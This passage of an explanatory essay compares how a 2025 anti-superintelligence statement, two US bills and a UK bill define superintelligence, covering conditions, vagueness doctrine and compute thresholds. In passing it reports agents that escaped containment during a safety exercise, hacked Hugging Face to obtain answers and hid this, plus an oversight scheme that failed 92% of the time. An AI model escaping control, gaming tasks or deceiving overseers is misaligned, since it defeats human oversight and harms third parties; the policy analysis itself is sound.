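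Both conditions have to hold, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist wanted to lift it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, says in Hardin's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asks for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the condition that the public must support lifting the prohibition.

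The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or which country's public must approve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, collected the early arguments over it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, scientific agreement and public approval. Commercial aviation probably meets them today, but only after airlines had carried passengers for decades, and a prohibition on development would rule out that kind of experience with superintelligence.

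### The preamble and the press

The statement describes superintelligence only in its preamble, which warns that many leading companies aim to build AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. Liron Shapira, who hosted a debate about the statement on his podcast, chose the second meaning and spoke of a system that surpasses "the entire human species".

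The preamble uses these words to describe what companies want to build, so a person could sign the sentence below it without accepting them as a definition. Some readers still treated them as a definition, including Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory whom Zvi quotes. The press release gives a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all".

News outlets explained "superintelligence" in their own words. Fortune (2025) described AI "designed to surpass humans at many tasks", which might cover a program that plays fifty board games. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described AI "vastly more capable than humans", and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described AI that "outperforms the best human minds". Neither of these two phrases mentions a range of tasks. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon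 Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* treated superintelligence as another name for AGI. People who heard about the statement from different outlets could have signed it with quite different kinds of AI in mind.

### Who signed

The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 that evening. Three days later, Mindplex's critical essay *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) gave the total as over 30,000. The institute's next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put it at almost 65,000. By July 2026 the statement's own page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the institute's website gives 134,015, so the true total is uncertain.

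The signatories' names attracted more attention than their number. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

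The signatories had different reasons for signing. In the debate Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, whoever or whatever took over. Bannon feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some objected to what people in San Francisco jokingly call building a god.

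Some signatories did not seem to be discussing the same technology. In the press release, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, and said this was what big companies meant by "superintelligence". Software already on sale in 2025 could do those things. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote about AGI throughout his comment. A precise definition would probably have lost some of these people. A definition that required superhuman ability at nearly everything would have excluded the products that worried Gordon-Levitt, while one that covered those products might have lost scientists who only wanted to stop something far more powerful.

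The institute's open letter of March 2023 had been much more specific, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Zvi declined to sign and still calls it deeply flawed. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause then. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It asked for no particular action, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

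### Whether a call for a ban needs a definition

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. As Zvi recounts, Ball argued that any version detailed enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". He feared that the worldwide coordination needed for enforcement would mean a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

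In the debate with Tegmark, Ball said the missing definition mattered because a ban has to be a law and a law has to define superintelligence. He expected any definition to prohibit things people would want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of progress in some sciences into a decade, sped up AI research, and surpassed everyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous.

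Whether the statement would prohibit Ball's system depends on which description a legislature adopts. The preamble describes systems that outperform people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so his system might be allowed if it was poor at persuasion, politics or military strategy. Under the press release's wording, which is "most" cognitive tasks, the same system could well be illegal. Until the wording is chosen, neither Ball nor the supporters can show whether the statement would ban his system, and nobody can estimate what benefits a ban would sacrifice.

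Ball predicted that officials would in practice set the limit by model number, so they might allow GPT-6 but decide that GPT-7 was too frightening. Researchers would then have trouble meeting the statement's first condition, because he thinks they must build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. If the law let only one approved group do this, that group would have a monopoly on the technology. Ball told his critics that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball.

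Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that people can declare that they care about something before working out specific plans. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that societies ban unsafe technologies without handing all power to one body. Tegmark compared the statement to early campaigns against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before saying it should stop.

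Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict. The two bans also differ in timing. Campaigners against child labour could point to a seven-year-old in a cotton mill and argue later about fifteen-year-olds on farms. A ban on superintelligence has to stop the developer before the first clear case exists, so legislators have to settle the borderline cases at the start. Tegmark's comparison supports publishing a vague statement, but it is less useful to anyone who has to turn that statement into law.

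Zvi defends the statement as a way to create "common knowledge", which means that people share a view and know that others share it. A senator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh, but she may speak once she sees that Bannon and Rice both signed. This can work without a definition, but she learns only that many people oppose something called superintelligence, not whether they would support the same bill.

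He reads the statement as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, it would have little effect for years if sceptics such as Krishnan were right that the technology was far off. But regulators would still have to estimate that chance for each large project, and people who disagree about how close superintelligence is would give very different estimates.

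Tegmark said in the debate that he had left the statement vague on purpose, calling this "not a bug, but a feature". He hoped that public agreement would push experts to work out the details. Ball described the opposite experience with the AI Action Plan, which contains neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI", partly because, he said, its many authors would have struggled to agree on what the words meant. Vagueness helped the institute gather signatures because each signatory could supply a meaning, whereas a plan for government agencies had to give everyone the same instructions.

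### Tegmark's alternative to a definition

When pressed on how to write the law, Tegmark said it would not need to define superintelligence. He wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes companies show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A ban on medicines that leave babies without limbs would not have covered a drug that damaged their kidneys, so regulators ask for trials that test for every kind of harm. An AI company would similarly have to show that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government.

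Ball replied that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban on superintelligence. He also doubted the comparison, because aviation regulators do not ask a manufacturer to prove an aircraft will never crash. They check positive facts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, and it is hard to list equivalent facts about a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that companies could meet a numerical limit instead, and said that a nuclear operator must show the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

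Tegmark's proposal still defines what the law covers. He said companies would have to make their case for any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm". This effect-based definition is weak because it is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots, which plausible experts think cause harm. Such breadth is less of a problem in a licensing law than in a ban.

The choice of harms matters as well. Ball said he would not worry if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote "no". He would worry if a panel that included trade unions could also reject a model for displacing workers. Tegmark accepted that signatories had different concerns and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement about overthrowing the government. Such a requirement would satisfy Mullen but would not address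 Bannon's worry about jobs.

### Uncontrollable by definition

In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that "by definition" it would result in "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Fry's wording makes loss of control part of the definition of superintelligence, while the preamble lists it as a concern.

Suppose a legislature took him literally and defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks and that people cannot control. The statement's first condition would then require scientists to agree that developers will controllably build something that people cannot control. That requirement contradicts itself, so no discovery could satisfy it, and the prohibition would be permanent even though the statement sets conditions for lifting it.

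The same definition would also narrow the prohibition. If a company could control a system with all the same abilities, the system would not count as superintelligence, so the company would not need scientific consensus or public buy-in to build it.

| Invented system that outperforms all humans | Definition by capability alone | Definition that adds "and people cannot control it" |
|---|---|---|
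| Nobody can control it | Prohibited until both conditions hold | Prohibited permanently |
| Its developer can control it | Prohibited until both conditions hold | Never prohibited |
| Nobody knows whether anyone can control it | Prohibited until both conditions hold | Depends on who has to prove what |

The last row is the most realistic. If superintelligence is defined by capability alone, the prohibition applies even when nobody knows whether the system can be controlled. If the definition includes uncontrollability, as Fry's does, a prosecutor might have to prove that nobody could control the system, and an untested system would be permitted for lack of evidence. Fry's definition could therefore weaken the rule, though he clearly wanted to make it stricter.

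He may only have meant that loss of control would follow from superior ability. A machine that was better than everyone at hacking, persuasion and strategy might get around any restriction people devised. That is a serious argument, but it assumes that people cannot control something much more capable than they are, which researchers can investigate. Tegmark said that he and three students had studied a popular proposal for control, recursive scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. If superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, the failure rate would have been 100%, and they would not have needed to calculate it.

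Other signatories assumed that control was possible. Bengio said in the same press release that, to advance safely toward superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design AI that cannot harm people. That research could never succeed under Fry's definition.

Tegmark made a similar slip in his closing remarks when he said that "by definition" none of his listeners could earn any money after someone built superintelligence. The preamble concerns cognitive tasks, so a plumber might still find work until robots could do the job. Audiences might pay to hear a human singer, and a constitution might require human judges. Wages could still collapse, but that is a prediction about the economy and does not follow from the definition.

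Dean Ball's 2026 essay *2023* complains about people who claim that superintelligence could do some extraordinary thing because "it's superintelligence", and who then conclude that governments must ban it. Ball replies that intelligence does not make a system all-knowing. He gives the example of a dry planet that is about to get rain. He argues that no machine, however clever, could predict exactly where every river would run in 50 years, because no calculation would be faster than waiting to see. He thinks that taking over the world would involve many such obstacles, as well as secrets that nobody can deduce and a need for money.

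Ball is right that a capability-based definition does not imply unlimited power. A system could forecast better than every human and still fail to predict the rivers in his example. But to defeat people, a machine would only need to predict and plan better than they do, so the example does not show that it would fail. He also says he would support a ban if he believed AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery almost instantly. His disagreement with the signatories is therefore largely about what such machines could do in the world.

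A definition of superintelligence that leaves out control lets both sides state their disagreement about the risk. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast, that superintelligence was at least 80% likely within 20 years. In his debate with Tegmark, he put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people well below 1%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% without regulation. If superintelligence meant a system that nobody could control, Ball's two estimates would be hard to reconcile, and he would need another word for the system he expects.

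### What campaigners asked for next

No country has enacted the statement's prohibition, although legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom later wrote bills with their own definitions. Some critics expected any ban to fail, whatever its wording. Mindplex argued that companies and armies wanted superintelligence too much to stop, and that a Western ban would move the research to China or criminals.

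The broad coalition later took on wider aims. In March, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a set of principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The stated purpose of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is to keep humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

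Bannon moved toward something like Tegmark's licensing plan. OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026) reports that in May he and more than 60 other conservatives asked Trump to require government testing and approval before companies release advanced AI. This requirement would restrict only release, whereas the statement opposed development.

In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute by calling for licensing before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also called for a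 halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement" (AI improving AI). Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, repeated the institute's call to limit recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower target than superintelligence, and regulators could look for it inside a laboratory before a superintelligence existed, but it also needs a definition. Ball told Tegmark that every general-purpose technology improves itself in some sense, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers. Tegmark replied that those loops had always had humans in them. A law based on his distinction would have to say how much human involvement is enough. An engineer who checks every change an AI makes to its successor is clearly part of the loop, but one who starts the process on Friday and reads a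 summary on Monday may not be.

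## Two bills in the US Congress

Two US bills define superintelligence, and both mention AI that can modify itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 in September of that year. Under that bill, a system must have three abilities to count as superintelligent, and one of them is self-modification. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act a year later. Their bill would prohibit systems that can modify themselves, whether or not they are superintelligent.

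The bills also differ greatly in what happens when a system meets their definitions. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to study whether superintelligence is coming. Sanders and Casar want prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who build it and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, for their companies. Their published summary shares several phrases with Hawley and Blumenthal's older bill, including "can easily be modified to exhibit" and "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The sponsors of the ban may have borrowed language written for a research programme.

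### The Hawley and Blumenthal definition

Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, artificial superintelligence is AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

1. It can let a machine or program work "autonomously and effectively" for long periods on broad goals, in settings without fixed limits.
2. It can let a machine or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in most domains or tasks.
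3. It can let a machine or program "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change how it works, without help, so that it "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The bill adds that this poses "substantial and unprecedented risks" to humanity.

The performance condition describes AGI, because a system only has to match people across most tasks, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to exceed them greatly in virtually all domains. The bill's opening passage describes a higher level than the performance condition does, since it refers to AI advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". A system that matched people in 14 domains out of 20 could therefore meet the performance condition for superintelligence before it reached the human level in that passage.

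The self-modification condition could keep ordinary AGI out of the definition, but its wording is loose. A system meets it by "potentially" having a capacity that "could plausibly" get around its overseers, even if it has never escaped oversight or been proven able to. A coding agent that can edit its own instructions might already qualify. The words about unprecedented risks would make the condition stricter if a court required proof of those risks, but would add nothing if the court read them as Congress's description of such systems.

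These uncertainties would do little harm, because the duties apply to anyone who develops a system with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, whether or not the system meets the definition. Such a developer would have to join a testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. It could not release the system without taking part in the programme, and it would be fined at least $1 million a day for a violation. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have none of these duties, even if its system had all three characteristics.

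Officials would use the definition of superintelligence when advising Congress. The programme would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalization. Officials who disagreed about the meaning of "most domains" could explain their disagreement in a report and revise the report the following year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would be permanent.

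### How "and" and "or" change what a definition covers

Suppose a regulator examines 100 AI systems. Thirty can work alone for long periods, 20 match people across most tasks, and 10 could modify themselves to get around oversight. If a definition requires all three abilities, it covers at most 10 systems and possibly none, because the three groups might not overlap. If any one ability is enough, it covers between 30 and 60. Adding a fourth ability could only narrow the first definition and broaden the second.

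The choice between "and" and "or" also affects what each side has to do in a court case. Under "and", a developer can win by defeating a single condition, for example by showing that its system cannot work without supervision, but under "or" it has to defeat every one.

Under the Sanders and Casar summary, a system could qualify as superintelligence either by matching or exceeding people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or by having "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The second criterion is effect-based, so it could cover a system that was superb at cyberwarfare and poor at everything else, which a test of general performance would miss.

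The conjunctions within each alternative also affect what the definition covers. A system need only "match or exceed" people, so AGI is enough. The part about humanity's disempowerment requires that a system be able to "plan and execute" it, which would exclude a model that could write an excellent plan for a coup but had no means of carrying it out.

The summary adds that disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and "undermining" is a much weaker word than "overthrowing". A program that flooded social media with false claims about election results might undermine a government. A defendant would argue that undermining is listed as an example of disempowerment, so it must be serious enough to disempower humanity. That seems the better reading, but a drafter could avoid the argument by deleting "or undermining".

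### Whether the wording changed before introduction

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 but had not yet released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Senate version, S. 5493, followed on 23 September. That day, the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds". On 25 September, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

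| Account | Standard | Range | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Match or exceed people | A broad range of domains or tasks | Disempowering humanity, including by undermining the US government |
| Associated Press, 23 September | Exceed people | Not given | Destroying or disempowering humanity |
| Roll Call, 23 September | Exceed people | Across domains | Destroying humanity |
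| Stan, 25 September | Beat people | Most domains or tasks | Destroying or disempowering humanity |

The sponsors probably removed "match" before they introduced the bill, since all three reports on the introduced version say that a system must do better than people. However, the reports are paraphrases, and a journalist could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed". The sponsors' own wording also varied. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", issued on the same day as the summary with "match or exceed".

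If the sponsors made these changes, the definition became narrower in two ways. Under the summary, a system that equalled people in eight of 20 domains might qualify, since eight unrelated domains could be "a broad range". Under Stan's account, it would have to beat people in at least 11. Neither version requires a large margin, so a system slightly better than people in 11 domains and useless in the other nine would count as superintelligent, although Bostrom's definition would exclude it.

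None of the accounts specifies which people the system must outperform. As with the capability scales, the bill could cover far more systems if the comparison is with average adults rather than specialists.

### What "can easily be modified" adds

A definition that covered only what a system does today would be easy to avoid. A company could build a superintelligence, train it to refuse any task longer than an hour, and argue that it could not work autonomously. If an engineer could remove that restriction in an afternoon, the system would still meet the definition because of the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit". The phrase would also discourage developers from deliberately leaving one required skill weak to avoid the definition, a loophole in the 2017 Senate bill on AGI.

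The phrase also covers improvements from software added to a model, such as the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. An examiner who tested only the model would miss these improvements.

But "easily" depends on who is making the change. OpenAI has staff and computers that a hospital does not, so a modification might be routine for the company that built a model and impossible for a customer. It is also unclear how much time and money an easy modification can take. One that takes one person a weekend and $500 presumably qualifies, and one that takes 200 engineers a year does not, but the word does not settle the cases in between.

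What is easy also changes with time. Suppose a university downloads a model in January, when nobody knows how to make it superintelligent. In June a researcher publishes an easy method for doing so. The university's file has not changed, but the model now meets the definition. A ban would need to give the university time to delete the file or hand it over.

In the sponsors' summary, the phrase about modification applies only to general ability. The alternative, about disempowering humanity, covers systems that "have" sufficient capabilities and does not mention modification. A specialised cyberwarfare system that needed one more component to become catastrophic might therefore fall outside both parts of the definition, even if the component was cheap.

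### The ban on precursor traits

The most far-reaching part of the Sanders and Casar bill concerns systems that are not yet superintelligent. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Del Schlangen's November article for the libertarian magazine Reason. It lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. Using a system only inside the company would count as deployment.

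One listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also names the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the models that leading laboratories already have. His evidence includes the sponsors' claim, in a September press release, that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. He also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates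 research, but they would have less room to argue about "automate", which has no such qualifier.

An incident that Sanders cited when announcing the bill supports the same conclusion. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. If that account is right, the agents displayed at least two of the listed traits, hacking and deception.

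The criticism is therefore a persuasive reading of the bill, but it does not show that the sponsors made a mistake. Casar himself pointed reporters to the precursor ban. A ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late, so someone who fears superintelligence has good reason to forbid the steps toward it. The objection is stronger against the bill's title and the way the sponsors present the bill. A voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence would probably not expect the ban to cover a model that programmers use at work.

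Companies might be able to keep some existing models by removing the traits. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The capacity to speed up AI research would be much harder to remove, because it consists largely of skill in programming, mathematics and running experiments. A model without those skills would be far less useful to a bank or a drug company.

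### A frontier model and a chess program

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" after its release. The table compares it with a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal: works alone for long periods toward broad goals | Arguably | No |
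| Hawley and Blumenthal: matches people across most domains or tasks | Disputed | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal: might modify itself and get around oversight | Arguably | No |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal: all three** | **Disputed** | **No** |
| Sanders and Casar, summary: matches people across a broad range | Probably | No |
| Sanders and Casar, as Stan describes the bill: beats people in most domains or tasks | Disputed | No |
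| Sanders and Casar: could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | No public evidence | No |
| Sanders and Casar: has at least one precursor trait | Very probably | Possibly, if it trains itself |

Astra's classification under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill depends mainly on which tasks are assessed. Astra is much stronger at mathematics than at realistic office work, so an examiner who chose mostly mathematical tasks would reach a different conclusion from one who chose mostly office tasks.

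Under the ban, Brockman's remark could have legal consequences. If a system only has to "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks to be banned, a company president who suggests that his product is AGI comes close to admitting that it is illegal. The remark would be much weaker evidence if the system had to exceed people, because AGI only roughly matches them. Brockman also spoke only of an era and did not define AGI, so a prosecutor would have to show that he meant Astra itself and was referring to the same kind of ability that the bill covers.

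The chess program is clearly not superintelligent under either bill, but the precursor ban might still cover it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting how it evaluated positions. On a literal reading, such a program modifies its own functions, and a poker program that bluffs deceives humans. A court could avoid these results by holding that a trait counts only if it could actually lead to superintelligence in that system. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a requirement of general ability, joined to the list of traits by "and". Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, AlphaZero's self-training would not matter, because the program does not meet the other two conditions.

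### The case for the ban

Roll Call quotes Sanders as saying that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar objected to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said no other industry is allowed to do. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

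Some people who build AI agree with them. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Neither argument depends on exactly how the law defines superintelligence, so both men could support a ban while preferring a different definition.

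Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had testified for Ohio's bill on AI sentience, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously. However, he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek one, a task Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union.

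### Fair notice and a 20-year sentence

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough that an ordinary person can work out what it forbids and that police, prosecutors and juries cannot apply it however they like. Courts call a law that fails either requirement "void for vagueness" and will not enforce it.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma provision that made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". The Court found this wording too vague because workers doing the same job earned different amounts and nobody could tell where a locality ended. A test based on human performance in "most domains" has similar problems, since people's abilities vary even more than their wages and nobody has drawn the boundaries between domains.

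The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence may be more vulnerable. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down as too vague a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. A jury applying "could lead to" would have to imagine how an existing system might develop into something that nobody has built.

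Prosecutors would have good replies. The Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to assess the risk in what a defendant actually did, and a jury in an AI case would have a real system to consider. Experts could try the supposedly easy modification and report what happened. US law also tolerates some uncertainty in how serious crimes are defined. In 1913 the Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, even though businesspeople have to judge how much restraint is too much.

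A developer whose system clearly met the definition would also be unlikely to escape it by arguing that other cases are harder to classify. If a machine outperformed every specialist in medicine, law, engineering and strategy, its maker could hardly claim to be surprised that the definition covered it. The doctrine would matter most to developers whose systems are near the boundary, and the leading models of late 2026 are close to it under several versions of the wording.

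Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In US criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An engineer who had never considered that her model might qualify would therefore have a defence. Courts also sometimes accept a vaguer law when it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, but that requirement helps only if the rule is clear enough for her to recognise the risk. If experts cannot agree on what "most domains" means, almost everyone at a leading laboratory knows that a jury might decide against them.

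The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is defined much more precisely than its permanent ban, which depends on vaguer terms. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley and Blumenthal threshold, so a company would know before starting a training run whether it was covered. The pause would begin at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

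The department's rules could make those terms more precise, for example by listing the domains and naming the comparison group. After the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, relying on the department's own interpretation of an unclear statute would be risky, so Congress would do better to give the department explicit authority to define the terms. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill offers a more cautious model. It lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", but the change takes effect only if Congress approves it by law. This procedure does not cover the definition of superintelligence, which would need an ordinary amendment.

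### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed neither bill. The Senate referred the Hawley and Blumenthal bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no floor debate as of June 2026. Cappelletti gave the ban "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the current Congress does not pass the bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

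In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement an important priority for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

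## The UK bill that defines superintelligence by loss of control

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by loss of control rather than by comparing machines to people. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, so it did not come from the government. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write the text.

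### The definitions

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft it published before Sobel introduced the bill, starts by defining an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to changes around it "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This covers a language model, because nobody writes out its answers beforehand, but not a pocket calculator, because its designers fixed the response to every key. It also excludes a computer worm that follows a hand-written script, however much damage the worm does.

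The draft then defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The system must be able to do this because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities in their work, namely the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

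Any one of the five verbs is enough. A system might neutralise the police by cutting off their radios and databases during a riot, or subvert the army by sending forged orders that soldiers obey.

The definition concerns the state's control rather than the developer's, so a system that obeyed its developer perfectly could still meet it if the developer could use it to disable the army. A system that escaped from its developer's servers would not necessarily meet it, for example if it only played chess online.

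### What the wording gains

An effect-based definition like this one avoids several problems with capability scales. Nobody has to list the cognitive tasks, choose between average adults and specialists, or decide how large a margin counts as "greatly" exceeding them. The definition also stays the same when models saturate a test. It does not mention sentience, so judges who disagree about whether machines have minds, or ever could, could apply it in the same way.

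The UK definition also includes the outcome that its drafters fear, so it excludes some very capable systems. If the brilliant but fairly harmless system that Dean Ball imagined could not get past the police or the army, it would not be a superintelligence under this definition, although it might be one under the looser descriptions that accompanied the 2025 statement.

Stephen Fry's description of superintelligence as uncontrollable would have exempted any system that its owner could control. The UK wording has no such exemption, because a company's control over a system does not remove its capability to defeat the authorities. However, the draft does not specify whether "can" includes what a system could do after someone removed its safeguards. The US bills cover this case with the phrase "can easily be modified". A British prosecutor would have to argue that a model trained to refuse every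 request to hack can already cause the damage.

### A narrow hacking system

A system might be able to break into computer networks better than any human team but do nothing else. It would probably count as a superintelligence under the bill if it could shut down military communications and police databases, even though Bostrom would call it narrow. Calling it a superintelligence would surprise most readers, but covering it is not obviously a mistake, because the drafters want to prevent this kind of damage.

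A system that attacks hospitals is a harder case. Sobel told the Commons in June that a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. An AI that could repeat the attack across the country might kill people without stopping the army or police from working. A prosecutor could argue that it circumvents the police because they could not stop it. But then every criminal tool that escapes detection would also circumvent the police, and only the words "serious damage" would keep an effective phishing program from counting as a superintelligence.

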